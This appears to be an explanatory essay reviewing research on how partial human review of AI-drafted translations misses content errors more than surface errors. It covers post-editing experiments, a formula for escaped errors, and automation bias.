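# What partial human review of AI-drafted work systematically misses

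## How review can be partial, and how missed errors are counted

AI systems now draft translations, computer programs and medical notes, and people often read these drafts before anyone relies on them. A review is partial if it covers only some of the ways a draft can be wrong. For example, a museum visitor looking at a picture book with lit-up figures writes in Spanish *Vi una historia cobrar vida*, "I saw a story come to life", and the English translation reads "I saw history come to life". Someone who reads only the English will find nothing wrong, because the sentence is grammatical and idiomatic. The English suggests a display about the past, and only the Spanish shows that the visitor meant a story.

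The sentence comes from an experiment in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw Spanish messages beside their English translations and chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose correctly less often when the translation was misleading. The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well did about equally well whatever the error. *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) had already called such output "fluently inadequate".

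The problem extends beyond translation because AI systems increasingly do work that no single person can check. Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise work that is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided, for instance by having a second AI system point out faults. When such a method ends with a human judgement, its value depends partly on which errors the person misses.

### Drafts, references and kinds of error

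A draft is the text, code or note that an AI system produced and that a person has to check. Its reference is whatever it must be true to: the original text, the specification of a program, the patient's visit or record. (Researchers who score translation systems use "reference" differently, for a human translation with which they compare the machine's.)

A surface error is one a reader can see from the draft alone. A content error is one a reader can find only by comparing the draft with its reference or with outside knowledge. An omission is a content error in which something that should be in the draft is missing.

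| | Translation | Code | Clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The original text | The specification | The visit and the patient's record |
| Surface error | A verb in the wrong form | A confusing variable name | A garbled sentence |
| Content error | "History" for "story" | Rounding up where the specification asks for rounding down | A dose the doctor never prescribed |
| Omission | A missing clause | No check for a case the specification names | An allergy the patient mentioned |

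Translation research makes nearly the same distinction between fluency, which is how natural and grammatical a text is, and adequacy, which is how far it keeps the meaning of the original. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that a judge can assess fluency largely from the translation alone but needs the original as well to assess adequacy. They give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. If a translation says the proposal was Mohan's when the target language could have kept the ambiguity, it has added information, and nobody who reads only the translation could suspect it.

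Reviewers can sometimes use outside knowledge in place of the reference. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, lists a cat "very protective of her pups" among the sample errors. A reader who has never seen the original will guess that the word should be "kittens".

The parallel between the three fields is weakest for code. A programmer can see, without opening the specification, that a function divides by the length of a list and doesn't handle an empty one. This fault is visible in the draft, like a surface error, but it can do as much damage as any content error. The errors visible in a draft translation are often the less serious ones, but the same isn't true of code, so researchers studying code review have to state which faults a reader could have found from the code alone.

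### Four ways in which review is partial

Review can be partial because the reference is missing, the instructions limit the check, a tool steers the reviewer's attention, or the reviewer lacks a skill. Several of these limits may affect the same reviewer at once.

*On nature and causes of observed MT errors* (Popović, 2021) measures how much evaluators miss when they cannot see the source text. Fifteen evaluators marked errors in English user reviews that ten systems had translated into Croatian or Serbian. They first marked whatever they found hard to understand, without seeing the English, and then marked errors of meaning with the English in front of them. Of the words marked as errors of meaning, 34% were words the same evaluator had earlier found perfectly comprehensible. The share was 4% for words that exist in neither language, 29% for mistranslations, and 82% for omissions. When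 one person judged comprehension and another judged meaning, the overall figure rose to 45% and the figure for omissions to 88%. Conversely, 42% of the words marked as incomprehensible turned out to be adequate translations.

Instructions can narrow a check even when the reviewer has the original text. Post-editing, the correction of a machine translation by hand, comes in two grades. The International Organization for Standardization's standard 18587 (ISO, 2017) defines full post-editing as work toward a product comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing aims at "a merely comprehensible text" and doesn't attempt to make it comparable to a human translation. Read literally, the definition of light post-editing would let "I saw history come to life" stand, since it is comprehensible. The standard names accuracy among the purposes of post-editing in general, but its requirements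 cover only full post-editing, and it discusses light post-editing in a non-binding annex.

Industry guidelines define light post-editing differently. Under the Translation Automation User Society's guidelines, which O'Brien reproduces, light post-editors should produce a semantically correct translation with nothing accidentally added or left out, but they need not improve style or flow. Light post-editing then leaves surface errors behind on purpose but should still catch content errors. O'Brien doubts that the grades of post-editing are workable, because organisations differ on what counts as an essential fix, and a sentence with two small grammatical slips needs only two quick edits, which could pass for either grade. So readers can't learn much from the term "light post-editing" in a study's description unless they also know what people were instructed to ignore.

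The 2017 edition is still current, though ISO's catalogue lists it as due for revision. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened a revised draft for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation. The comment period ends after the October 2026 publication date that Crossley had reported in *ISO 18587* for the Association of Translation Companies. According to Crossley, the revision keeps the distinction between light and full post-editing and lets the customer's specifications decide the level. Light post-editing is again an informative annex in the draft's table of contents.

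A tool that highlights suspect passages or proposes corrections changes where a reviewer looks. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, known from aviation and monitoring tasks. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. With a highlighting tool, this bias would lead reviewers to miss unmarked errors and to change marked passages that were correct. The report adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera found that mental load makes the bias worse.

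The draft is itself a suggestion, so automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has every document and no highlighting tool. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) borrows an explanation from survey research, where one person assigns a category to a respondent's answer and a second person verifies it. Verifiers correct too little because they expect the existing entry to follow some logic. Researchers therefore need to compare conditions to tell whether a reviewer missed errors because they could not see them or because they did not look.

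A reviewer can use a reference only with enough skill to understand it. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, all the museum visitors could see the original Spanish on the screen. Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed the errors of meaning. Those who knew no Spanish noticed neither problem, although native English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the experimenters tested their material. Readers may therefore miss even a surface error, one visible in the draft itself, perhaps because they hesitate to judge a translation when they can't follow the original.

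Reviewers who know both languages and have the source text may still be unable to judge a translation against it if the text is hard. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text beside one of two translations, one written for easy reading and the other revised to keep more of the source. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher. For complex literary and philosophical prose, they rated the two about the same, even though the more faithful version again kept more of the source. Participants gave one overall rating and corrected nothing, and the two sets of texts differed in genre as well as difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show which errors an editor would have missed.

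### What remains after review

Suppose a draft contains n_i errors of type i and review corrects a share c_i of them, the correction rate for that type. Then n_i(1 − c_i) errors of that type escape: they were in the draft and are still there after review. Of all the errors that remain, type i makes up the share

n_i(1 − c_i) / Σ_j n_j(1 − c_j)

where the sum runs over every type of error. An invented example shows what the formula does. (Researchers have made such counts for real post-editing too.)

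| | In the draft | Correction rate | Escaped | Share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 80 | 90% | 8 | 33% |
| Content errors | 20 | 20% | 16 | 67% |
| All errors | 100 | 76% | 24 | 100% |

The reviewer has removed three quarters of the errors, and the text reads far better than before. Content errors made up one fifth of the errors before review and make up two thirds of those that remain. This shift comes entirely from the difference between the two correction rates; if both had been 76%, the proportions would not have changed. The ratio of content to surface errors after review is the ratio before it multiplied by (1 − c_content)/(1 − c_surface), where c is the correction rate for each type. Here that is 0.25 × 0.8/0.1, or 2.

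The share of remaining errors that are content errors needs to be reported with their count. If the same reviewer became more careful about grammar and corrected 95% of the surface errors, content errors would rise to 80% of what remains, while their number stayed at 16. The draft would be no worse, but a reader who takes clean prose as a sign of careful checking would be even more likely to be misled.

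To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it and then repair it, and either step can fail. If a reviewer notices a share d_i of the errors of type i and correctly repairs a share r_i of those, the correction rate is c_i = d_i × r_i. Noticing half the errors and correctly repairing four fifths of that half gives a correction rate of 40%. O'Brien gives the example of a machine translation in which a report "reiterates the instinct of modern language" into the curriculum of primary schools. The intended meaning was that bringing modern languages back to primary schools would be timely. Anybody can see that the translation is wrong, but a reviewer without the original could easily replace it with a smooth sentence that means something else. The error would then be harder to find than it was before review.

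Reviewers also introduce errors. If they add a_i errors of type i, the finished text contains n_i(1 − c_i) + a_i of them. Subtracting the new errors from the corrected ones would hide the difference between a reviewer who changes little and one who corrects many errors but adds many others. Popović's evaluators found some adequate words incomprehensible, and an editor working without the original might be tempted to change such words, which could introduce errors.

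All these quantities give a wrong dose and a wrong comma the same weight. Professional evaluation addresses this by weighting errors. The British Standards Institution's *Translation services: evaluation of translation output, general guidance* describes a scheme in which evaluators assign error types and penalty points, which add up to an error score. The scheme applies to post-edited text as well as raw machine output.

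### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

An escaped error is one the reviewer did not remove, so someone else has to know it was there for it to be counted. One way to count escaped errors is to plant errors in a draft and see which ones reviewers correct. The experimenter knows n_i exactly, can give every reviewer the same errors, and can vary one condition at a time.

The weakness is that the errors were constructed. Xiao and colleagues wanted short sentences about the museum, and naturally occurring mistakes were not practical for that. They sampled translations from several language models and fed the models Spanish sentences with misspellings or deletions, then had outside readers check that the results worked as intended. Some of the errors are convincing, like the one about history. Others, such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", look little like what a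 current system writes. The measured correction rate is too high if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, and too low if they are subtler. Planting errors lets the experimenter estimate c_i in the formula, but the experimenter also chooses the n_i, so the mix of errors left at the end of the experiment can't be used to infer the mix left in ordinary work.

Expert re-annotation starts from real drafts. Specialists who have the reference mark every error they find in the text before and after review, which gives natural values for both n_i and c_i. However, this method counts only the errors that the specialists notice, and specialists disagree. Popović reports agreement of 0.61 for errors of meaning and 0.51 for comprehension, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In a second set of translations, where evaluators were told only to highlight errors,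 agreement was 0.20, measured on eleven sentences that ten people had marked. Some of the marks reflected personal preference.

Omissions are undercounted the most. They made up only about 3% of the marked errors of meaning in the user reviews, which Popović considers too low because evaluators mostly marked a whole missing phrase only once. In the second set, evaluators were told not to mark omissions at all. If specialists tend to overlook the same errors as the reviewers they are assessing, those errors are never counted, and review looks more thorough than it was.

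Automatic scoring would be cheaper than either method, but it can miss the same errors the reviewers miss. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a metric that compares a machine translation with both the original and a human translation. When they kept a good machine translation but replaced the original with an unrelated sentence, the average score for German to English fell from 0.89 to 0.85. When they replaced the human translation instead, it fell to 0.43. The score depended little on the original, so a high score is weak evidence that no content errors remain.

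## Editing a translation without seeing the original

Experimenters can measure how much reviewers depend on the original by taking it away. Nitzke (2016), in *Monolingual post-editing*, analysed an experiment of this kind at the University of Mainz. Twelve professional translators and twelve translation students worked from English into German on newspaper articles and sociology texts of 100 to 148 words. Each translated two texts from scratch, post-edited two Google Translate drafts with the original in view, and edited two more without it. The texts rotated among the tasks to even out differences in difficulty. Participants had no time limit and could use the internet.

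Nitzke then counted the surface errors and content errors in the finished texts. Surface errors were mistakes in spelling, grammar, punctuation and spacing, and wrong words that a reader could spot without the English source. Content errors were wrong, missing or added information.

| Task | Surface errors per text | Content errors per text | Content errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
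| Editing without the original | 1.30 | 2.23 | 63% |
| Post-editing with the original | 1.56 | 0.30 | 16% |
| Translation from scratch | 1.47 | 0.61 | 29% |

Without the original, people left slightly fewer surface errors than in the other tasks, but seven times as many content errors as in ordinary post-editing. The small drop in surface errors may be due to less typing rather than better proofreading, since they typed only about a quarter as much as when they translated from scratch, and the program had no spell checker to catch typos.

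Most of the content errors were wrong information (1.95 per text), and only 0.16 per text were missing information. Nitzke didn't count the errors in the drafts, so correction rates can't be calculated, and editors may have introduced some of the content errors by misreading a clumsy draft. But since the same people worked on the same texts in every task, the difference of nearly two content errors per text is a good estimate of the effect of not seeing the original.

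Experience made no measurable difference to the number of errors. Nitzke scored experience by adding years of study to twice the years of professional work, then correlated the scores with error counts. The correlation was close to zero for both surface errors (0.01) and content errors (−0.06). Although 24 participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, the result makes sense, because much of a translator's skill lies in comparing two texts and here there was only one. The professionals were aware of the problem and rated their satisfaction with these texts at −0.68 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.18 for the texts they had post-edited with the original.

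One of the articles reported that China keeps close links with the Sudanese government, although the International Criminal Court in The Hague had charged one of its ministers with crimes against humanity. In one edited version, the government "was invited to a ministerial meeting on crimes against humanity" organised by the court. The German sentence uses *geladen*, which means "invited" when said of a guest and "charged" when said of a battery. Probably the machine translation used the battery sense of "charged", and the editor took the word to mean "invited" and built a sensible sentence around it. International courts do take part in meetings, so a later reader would have no reason to object.

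Another edited text stated that hunter-gatherer societies rarely have tourist guides. The English original had "full-time leaders". The mistake is at least odd enough to make a reader wonder, but the editor didn't change it.

Some editors tried to reconstruct the missing English by running the German draft back through Google Translate, without knowing that Google Translate had produced it. This can sometimes recover the English word behind a strange German one, but not anything the draft has lost. Nitzke suspects that it would have helped less with a different translation system. In about half the sessions, editors looked nothing up.

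### Which errors context can repair

In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) examined the same task sentence by sentence. They gave 48 translation students Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles, one about telephone habits and the other about an insect new to Britain. The drafts came from two systems, one statistical and one based on hand-written rules. Students could edit a sentence or mark it "nothing to correct" or "unintelligible". Koponen and Salmi collected 1,444 student versions of 120 machine-translated sentences.

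The students edited 1,036 of these, and 49.8% of the edited sentences had the right meaning. That figure includes sentences whose meaning had been right from the start:

| Meaning of the draft sentence | Right after editing | Wrong after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 213 | 60 |
| Wrong | 303 | 460 |

The students repaired 40% of the wrong sentences they edited and spoiled 22% of the right ones. They also marked 310 wrong sentences as unintelligible and passed nine as needing no correction. Counting those, they repaired 28% of the wrong sentences.

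These students almost never accepted a wrong sentence as it stood. They usually noticed that something was wrong but failed to correct it. A reader can see that a sentence is faulty without finding every error in it. One English sentence stated that people don't make many more or longer calls "even when people are given unlimited cheap or free calls". Ten words were missing from the draft, leaving roughly "even when people are called, does not increase significantly". Seven of the twelve students marked it unintelligible, and the other five failed to repair it. Everyone could see that the second half lacked a subject, but none of them changed "people are called", which was also wrong though it looked fine.

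Wrong word forms were the easiest errors to repair. When the draft used the plural form of "common" in a sentence about one spider, eleven of twelve students got the sentence right. Students could also fix scrambled relations between words when general knowledge left only one sensible reading. Every student corrected a draft in which a factory director forbade mobile phones to enter the factory floor, since they knew that people carry phones in.

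Students found the same kind of error much harder to correct when several occurred together. The article on the insect mentioned scientists who want to give a new species "a proper name – that is to say, a Latin one". One system's translation of this contained three errors, and ten of eleven students recovered the meaning. The other system's had eleven errors, mostly wrong endings, and only one of twelve students recovered the meaning, although the words were in the right order.

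The students usually couldn't correct mistranslated idioms or restore missing content. One system turned "a decade and a half" into "quite a decade". Some students deleted "quite a", which made the sentence smoother, but nobody guessed that the period was fifteen years. The draft no longer contained that information, whereas a wrong ending scrambles information that is still there. Context can help a reader choose between possible meanings, but it rarely supplies a missing number or clause.

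A failed repair can also make the text worse. The entomologist in the article doubted that climate change was responsible for Britain's new inhabitants, meaning the insects. The draft dropped the word "new" and got one word ending wrong, making climate change accountable to Britain's inhabitants. One student edited this to say that the entomologist doubted Britain's inhabitants were responsible for climate change. The edit replaced visible nonsense with a clear statement of an opinion the scientist never expressed.

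A smaller experiment found a similar split between language and meaning in German, but not in French. In *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013) recruited four users of a Norton software support forum for each language to edit machine-translated posts. Raters scored each segment, usually a sentence, before and after editing.

| | Fluency improved | Fidelity to the original improved | Fidelity worsened |
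|---|---|---|---|
| German, without the original | 67% | 43% | 28% |
| German, with the original | 70% | 56% | 20% |
| French, without the original | 63% | 67% | 15% |
| French, with the original | 63% | 64% | 11% |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the French volunteers may have known the products better, or that their English mattered less to the result. The comparison has other weaknesses. The two conditions used different posts and different instructions. Volunteers with the original were told to aim for the right meaning, and those without it were told to make the text fluent and clear. Each language had one rater, who knew which version was which. The German result agrees with Nitzke's, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

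### When subject knowledge can replace the original

Editors who know the subject have an advantage because they can rule out readings that a layperson would accept. Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, saw signs of this among ten Edinburgh students who edited English machine translations of Arabic and Chinese news stories. The students could see the originals but couldn't read either script. A sentence counted as correct only if it had the right meaning and was in good English. On average, the students got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones right, roughly half the rate of professional translations, which scored only 61% and 66%.

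Results varied widely between stories. When students simply edited the machine's draft, they got 10% of the sentences right in an Arabic story about a car bomb and 45% in one about Iraqi security forces. Professional translations of the Iraqi story scored 50%. Koehn takes this variation as a hint that knowledge of the subject matters. But the machine's draft of the Iraqi story also had a better automatic score, so the students may just have had a better draft to edit.

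Koehn's examples show the limits of such knowledge. The machine draft of a sports story garbled a statement that the match against Colombia would probably be the last of the tournament for the US team and its goalkeeper, Keller. One student worked this out, but another made it the final performance of both teams. General knowledge could not have led the students from "Strong Zhuo", the machine's rendering of a name in the Chinese, to Johndroe, the actual speaker.

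In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (2014), Schwartz reported a far better result. One editor who knew the field but no French edited a translation of a French research article about machine-translating a literary text. For each of the article's 241 segments, the editor saw drafts from three systems and could combine them freely. The editor felt confident about 209 segments (86.7%) and referred the rest to someone who knew French.

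The 86.7% therefore measures the editor's confidence. Schwartz checked that confidence by asking a bilingual judge to rate the segments. The often-quoted 96.5% is the share of the 209 confident segments that received the top rating, for English that fully conveyed the French. (The paper's table gives 202 of 209, which is nearer 96.7%.) Nobody rated the raw drafts, so the 96.5% isn't a correction rate, and we can't tell how many of those segments were already right before editing.

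The confidence was still mostly justified, which counts in favour of subject knowledge. It is less clear how much of the success subject knowledge explains, because Schwartz had only one editor and one document, and no layperson edited the same article for comparison. Having three drafts would also have helped, since disagreements between them can alert an editor to problems that a single draft would not reveal. In an earlier experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, eight editors who knew no Russian got 57% of sentences originally written in Russian right, but the language, texts and judging were all different.

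Seven of the confident segments fell short, four of them in minor ways. In the French original of one of the more serious cases, current techniques produce translations whose quality keeps rising. The edited English was "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." An expert would find that sentence believable and so would have no reason to suspect a missing clause.

Subject knowledge can substitute for the original when the field allows only one sensible reading, as it often does with technical terms and standard procedures. It helps much less with facts specific to one document. One of the professional translations in Koehn's material put two days of rain in Mumbai at 243 centimetres instead of 243 millimetres. A reader who knew something about rainfall could question that figure without knowing Chinese. If the translator had written 234 millimetres, the reader would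 have needed the original to find the mistake.

### When the draft reads well

All of these experiments used systems that predate neural machine translation, the technology behind most current translation tools. When the older systems got the meaning wrong, the sentence often read badly too. In Koponen and Salmi's material, 90 of the 120 raw sentences had the wrong meaning, and 87 of those 90 also contained language errors. Bad Finnish was a fairly reliable sign of a mistranslation, and a student who had already seen dozens of bad sentences had good reason to distrust the rest.

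Errors by neural systems and language models are harder to notice from the translation alone. Of the words Popović's evaluators marked as errors of meaning in neural translations, a third had earlier seemed perfectly comprehensible to them. The share was 43% for hallucinations (output unrelated to the original), although these were rare. The evaluators also judged omissions more serious when they could see the English original. Of the omitted material they marked, they called 54% a major error when they had the original and 22% when they didn't.

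Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about review without the original. Four professional translators marked errors in Brazilian Portuguese translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages, produced in 2024 by Microsoft's and DeepL's systems. They worked first from the Portuguese alone, with the whole document in view, and a week later with the English beside it. Picinini and Castilho classed 325 of the 333 reported errors, about 98%, as detectable from the Portuguese. For example, one translation used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room, and the help pages used the word for a hotel guest to refer to a "guest" on the website.

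This is good evidence that professionals can find many errors in neural output without the original. The 98% probably overstates how many they would find, because it covers only errors that somebody reported and the translators could carry marks from the first round over into the second. Individual translators' counts also changed more than the similar totals suggest. On one system's output, one translator marked 29 errors without the English and 13 with it, while another marked 71 without it and 81 with it. The translators were experienced eBay translators reading eBay's own pages, so they could often guess the English behind an awkward phrase. Most people who need a translation lack their knowledge of the subject and their command of the source language.

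Six of the eight errors that the editors could not have found were major. One translation called a mountain ridge "incredible" instead of steep. In another case, a help page said that customers can usually buy without an account, but the translation left out the next sentence, which said that they need one to bid in an auction.

The evidence that fluency misleads is clearer for readers who don't know the source language. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat, users reacted more strongly to clumsy language than to wrong meaning. Misleading translations led many of the museum visitors tested by Xiao and colleagues to choose the wrong picture, but the type of error made no significant difference to how confident they were in their choice. Familiarity with AI may not help much. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers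 who often used AI were no better than others at telling which translations came from a language model, and several remarked that the usual signs were missing. The study tested whether readers could recognise machine translation, not whether they could find errors in it, but the result suggests that style is becoming a poor guide to a text's origin.

Having the original on the screen doesn't always solve the problem. Mao and colleagues found that, for difficult prose, readers' ratings differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale between a version that shared 45% of its content words with the original and one that shared 14%. The "translations" were English rewrites of English texts, so a language barrier can't explain why readers didn't rate the fuller version much higher.

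Fluent output therefore makes content errors, especially omissions and plausible substitutions, harder to suspect, particularly for people who can't read the original. These studies don't show how many more such errors an editor would miss today, because the recent ones asked people to judge translations rather than correct them.

The risk is probably greatest in specialised texts. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), specialists checked language-model translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician, against the Greek. When one critical error was enough to fail a translation, 87% of those from an expository work passed, but only 43% of those from a previously untranslated work on drugs. Technical vocabulary was the main danger, and a reader without Greek might not notice when a fluent sentence named the wrong substance. The paper advises such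 readers to check the names of substances, body parts and diseases against other scholarship, which at least partly replaces checking against the original.

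## Post-editing with the original in view

Most professional post-editors have the original beside the draft, which lets them repair sentences they would otherwise have to guess at. The BBC tells readers who send in material that it will publish their names "unless you ask us not to", and a Finnish machine translation turned this into "except if you ask us to be". In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) showed five translation students the English and the Finnish. Four wrote correct Finnish with the right meaning, and the fifth deleted one word too many and left the sentence ungrammatical. In Koponen and Salmi's earlier experiment, students without the original could rarely restore missing words.

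But editors don't always look at the original. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) summarises an experiment by Volkart and colleagues in which translation students left about half of the machine's errors in place. The students worked almost as though they had no source text unless they were required to read it first. Editors could therefore still miss content errors more often than surface errors, either because they don't compare the two texts or because they compare them and don't see the problem.

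### What editors left behind at a translation company

Comparin and Mendes (2017), in *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, counted errors in translations from Unbabel, a company that combines machine translation with human post-editing. Google Translate translated travel descriptions and customer service emails from English into Italian, and an online community of translators edited the output. An annotator marked the errors before editing and again after the first round.

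| Type of error | Raw output | After editing | Reduction | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 848 | 83 | 90.2% | 77% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 236 | 55 | 76.7% | 21% | 32% |
| Names | 19 | 15 | 21% | 2% | 9% |
| Terminology | 0 | 14 | – | 0% | 8% |
| Style | 1 | 3 | – | 0% | 2% |
| All | 1,104 | 170 | 85% | 100% | 100% |

These counts show the shift in the mix of errors that the formula for escaped errors predicts. Before editing there were 0.28 accuracy errors for every fluency error. Of the accuracy errors 23.3% remained, against 9.8% of the fluency errors, so an accuracy error was about 2.4 times as likely to survive. Multiplying 0.28 by 2.4 gives roughly 0.66, which is the ratio of 55 to 83 in the edited texts. (The later counts include any errors that the editors added, so the true correction rates may be slightly higher than the reductions in the table.)

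Correction rates varied a lot within both fluency and accuracy. Editors removed nearly all the errors that wrecked a sentence, cutting word order errors from 106 to 4 and sentence structure errors from 50 to 1. But they cut capitalisation errors only from 52 to 19, a 63% reduction, which is smaller than the reduction for accuracy errors as a whole. Some accuracy errors, such as untranslated words, should also have been obvious from the Italian alone, but nine of the 27 in the raw output remained after editing. Comparin and Mendes suggest that editors overlook errors in articles and agreement because these often change the form of a word only slightly. The same could be true of a single wrong word in an otherwise good sentence. Wrong word choices were the most common accuracy error, and 37 of 165 remained.

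The number of wrong names fell only from 19 to 15, perhaps because a wrong name can look as plausible as the right one, although 19 cases are too few to conclude much. All six omissions disappeared, and omissions are the type of error that editors without the original find hardest to repair. But the annotator had filed a missing conjunction under "conjunctions" instead of "omission", so the six omissions are only part of what was missing from the drafts.

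The labelling also affects the main comparison. The annotation tool allowed only one label on any stretch of text, and where a word was wrong in two ways the annotator preferred the grammatical label. A word with both the wrong ending and the wrong meaning therefore counted as a fluency error in the raw output. If the editor corrected only the ending, the word counted as an accuracy error after editing. The figure of 236 is therefore too low, and editors corrected more than 76.7% of the accuracy errors. For the accuracy rate to match the 90.2% for fluency, the raw output would have needed about 562 accuracy errors, 326 more than the annotator marked. More than a third of the words labelled as fluency errors would have had to contain an accuracy error too. That seems a lot even for poor output, so part of the difference between the two rates is probably real.

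Terminology errors, such as departures from a client's glossary, rose from 0 to 14. Comparin and Mendes attribute this to the same masking, with the errors probably in the draft all along but hidden by worse ones. If these and the wrong names count as content errors, because a reader needs the original or the glossary to be sure of them, the share of content errors rises from 23% before editing to 49% after it.

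### Errors nobody noticed and errors repaired wrongly

Yamada's *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* describes one error that most editors overlooked and another that they tried to fix but got wrong. Twenty-eight English majors at Kansai University edited a Japanese machine translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs, with the English alongside. One sentence said that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple failed to deliver its own operating system. The machine translated "turned to" as "moved to", as if Amelio had changed jobs.

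The Japanese sentence sounded natural, and most students left it unchanged. It contained 38% of all the errors that remained in their work. They edited it less than the rest of the text. It scored 0.150 for editing, against an average of 0.210, on a scale where 0 means no change.

Another sentence said that Jobs "was credited in Toy Story (1995) as an executive producer". In the Japanese, he "became a member" as an executive producer. Students edited this sentence more than average (0.245), but it still contained 14% of the remaining errors. Some changed the verb to "invested money", which doesn't match the English, though as Yamada points out, it makes some sense because Jobs did invest in the company.

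Yamada infers what the students noticed from how much they changed, which is only indirect evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about the "credited" error, stating first that few students could detect it and later that most were aware of it but corrected it wrongly. The amount of editing supports the second account.

Both sentences had also caused the most trouble in Yamada's 2014 experiment with an older translation system. Yamada attributes the errors mainly to the students' limited English. A student who knows "turn to" only in the sense of changing direction or career will still think the mistranslation is right after comparing the Japanese with the English.

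Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every error that editors accept. For *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* (2017), Picinini and Ueffing examined 713 segments of eBay product descriptions, about 15,000 words, that a translator had post-edited from English into Brazilian Portuguese. Another language expert produced a fully corrected version, and Picinini and Ueffing counted the machine errors that the translator had left unchanged. They plotted how much the translator had changed over each run of 30 segments and excluded stretches where the translator had plainly not finished the job.

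They found 270 errors that the editor had accepted, or 18 per 1,000 words. From their own experience, they would consider a translation high quality if it had at most two per 1,000 words. In 54 cases the machine had chosen the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. In the phrase "of benefit to the bar", it translated "bar", meaning lawyers, as a place that serves drinks. "Neck pain" became "throat pain", and "parent and child" became "father and son". In another 22 cases the machine had attached a description to the wrong words. For example, in a phrase about veteran musicians, DJs and public speakers, it described only the musicians as veterans. The editor also let through 16 omissions.

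A Portuguese reader would have little reason to question "throat pain" or the DJs. But the same editor also left 15 words untranslated and accepted a translation that turned a "performance-conscious photographer" into, roughly, a photographer who had not passed out. These errors are obvious even without the original. The editor may have been tired, hurried or too ready to trust the machine.

Picinini and Ueffing call all 270 "bias errors" and describe them as conscious decisions to accept the machine's wording. The finished text can't show that, because an editor who considered a phrase and kept it would produce the same text as one who skipped it. They didn't count the errors the editor corrected, so the figure of 18 per 1,000 isn't a correction rate. It also comes from one editor working on statistical machine translation.

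The machine's draft seems to affect even a second professional check. At the European Commission, one translation expert post-edits a machine translation and another revises the result. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, compared the German versions from each stage. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a stylistic error, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. Vardaro and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine's wording had influenced the experts. Difficult sentences could produce the same pattern, because a sentence with one hard technical term may well contain another. Either way, a sentence that an editor has corrected may still contain other errors.

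Vardaro and colleagues followed this up with an eye-tracking experiment in *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*. Thirty language professionals from the Commission post-edited 100 machine-translated sentences while the researchers recorded their eye movements and typing. Some sentences contained a mistranslation, a wrong term, a wrong function word or a stylistic error, and others had no errors. Unlike the texts from Yamada's students, these recordings can help show whether an editor who left a mistranslation in place read straight past it or lingered on it and looked back, and so at least had a chance to judge it.

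### Whether fluent drafts make editors less careful

Yamada's two experiments suggest that people correct a smaller share of the errors when the draft is better. In 2014, 43 students edited Google's statistical machine translation of the same passage.

| | Statistical draft (2014) | Neural draft (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Average number left by each student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
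| Correction rate | 77.7% | 68% |

The students who had the neural draft produced better texts, with fewer than half as many major errors left, but they corrected a smaller share of the errors they were given. The smooth Japanese may have made them less suspicious, or the neural system may have already eliminated the easy errors, such as untranslated words and wrong particles. Yamada leans towards the second explanation. The neural system's errors were distributed much like those in the students' own translations, with mistranslation the most common, so the students had to correct the kinds of errors they tended to make themselves.

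A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole difference. Suppose the ten neural errors were also among the 31 statistical ones, and students corrected 68% of them in both cases. To reach 77.7% overall, students would have had to correct 82% of the other 21 statistical errors. Without those 21, the rate would drop to 68% even if students were just as attentive.

It isn't clear that the rate really dropped. Yamada used one text, and the groups of students came from different universities three years apart. In both experiments, individual students corrected between about 40% and 90% of the errors. Yamada's conclusion is also contradictory, since it says that the correction rates did not differ significantly but then gives a reason why the neural rate was poorer. Yamada compares both rates with a "professional quality standard" of 85%, but that figure is the overall reduction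 that Comparin and Mendes measured at Unbabel, and they didn't propose it as a standard.

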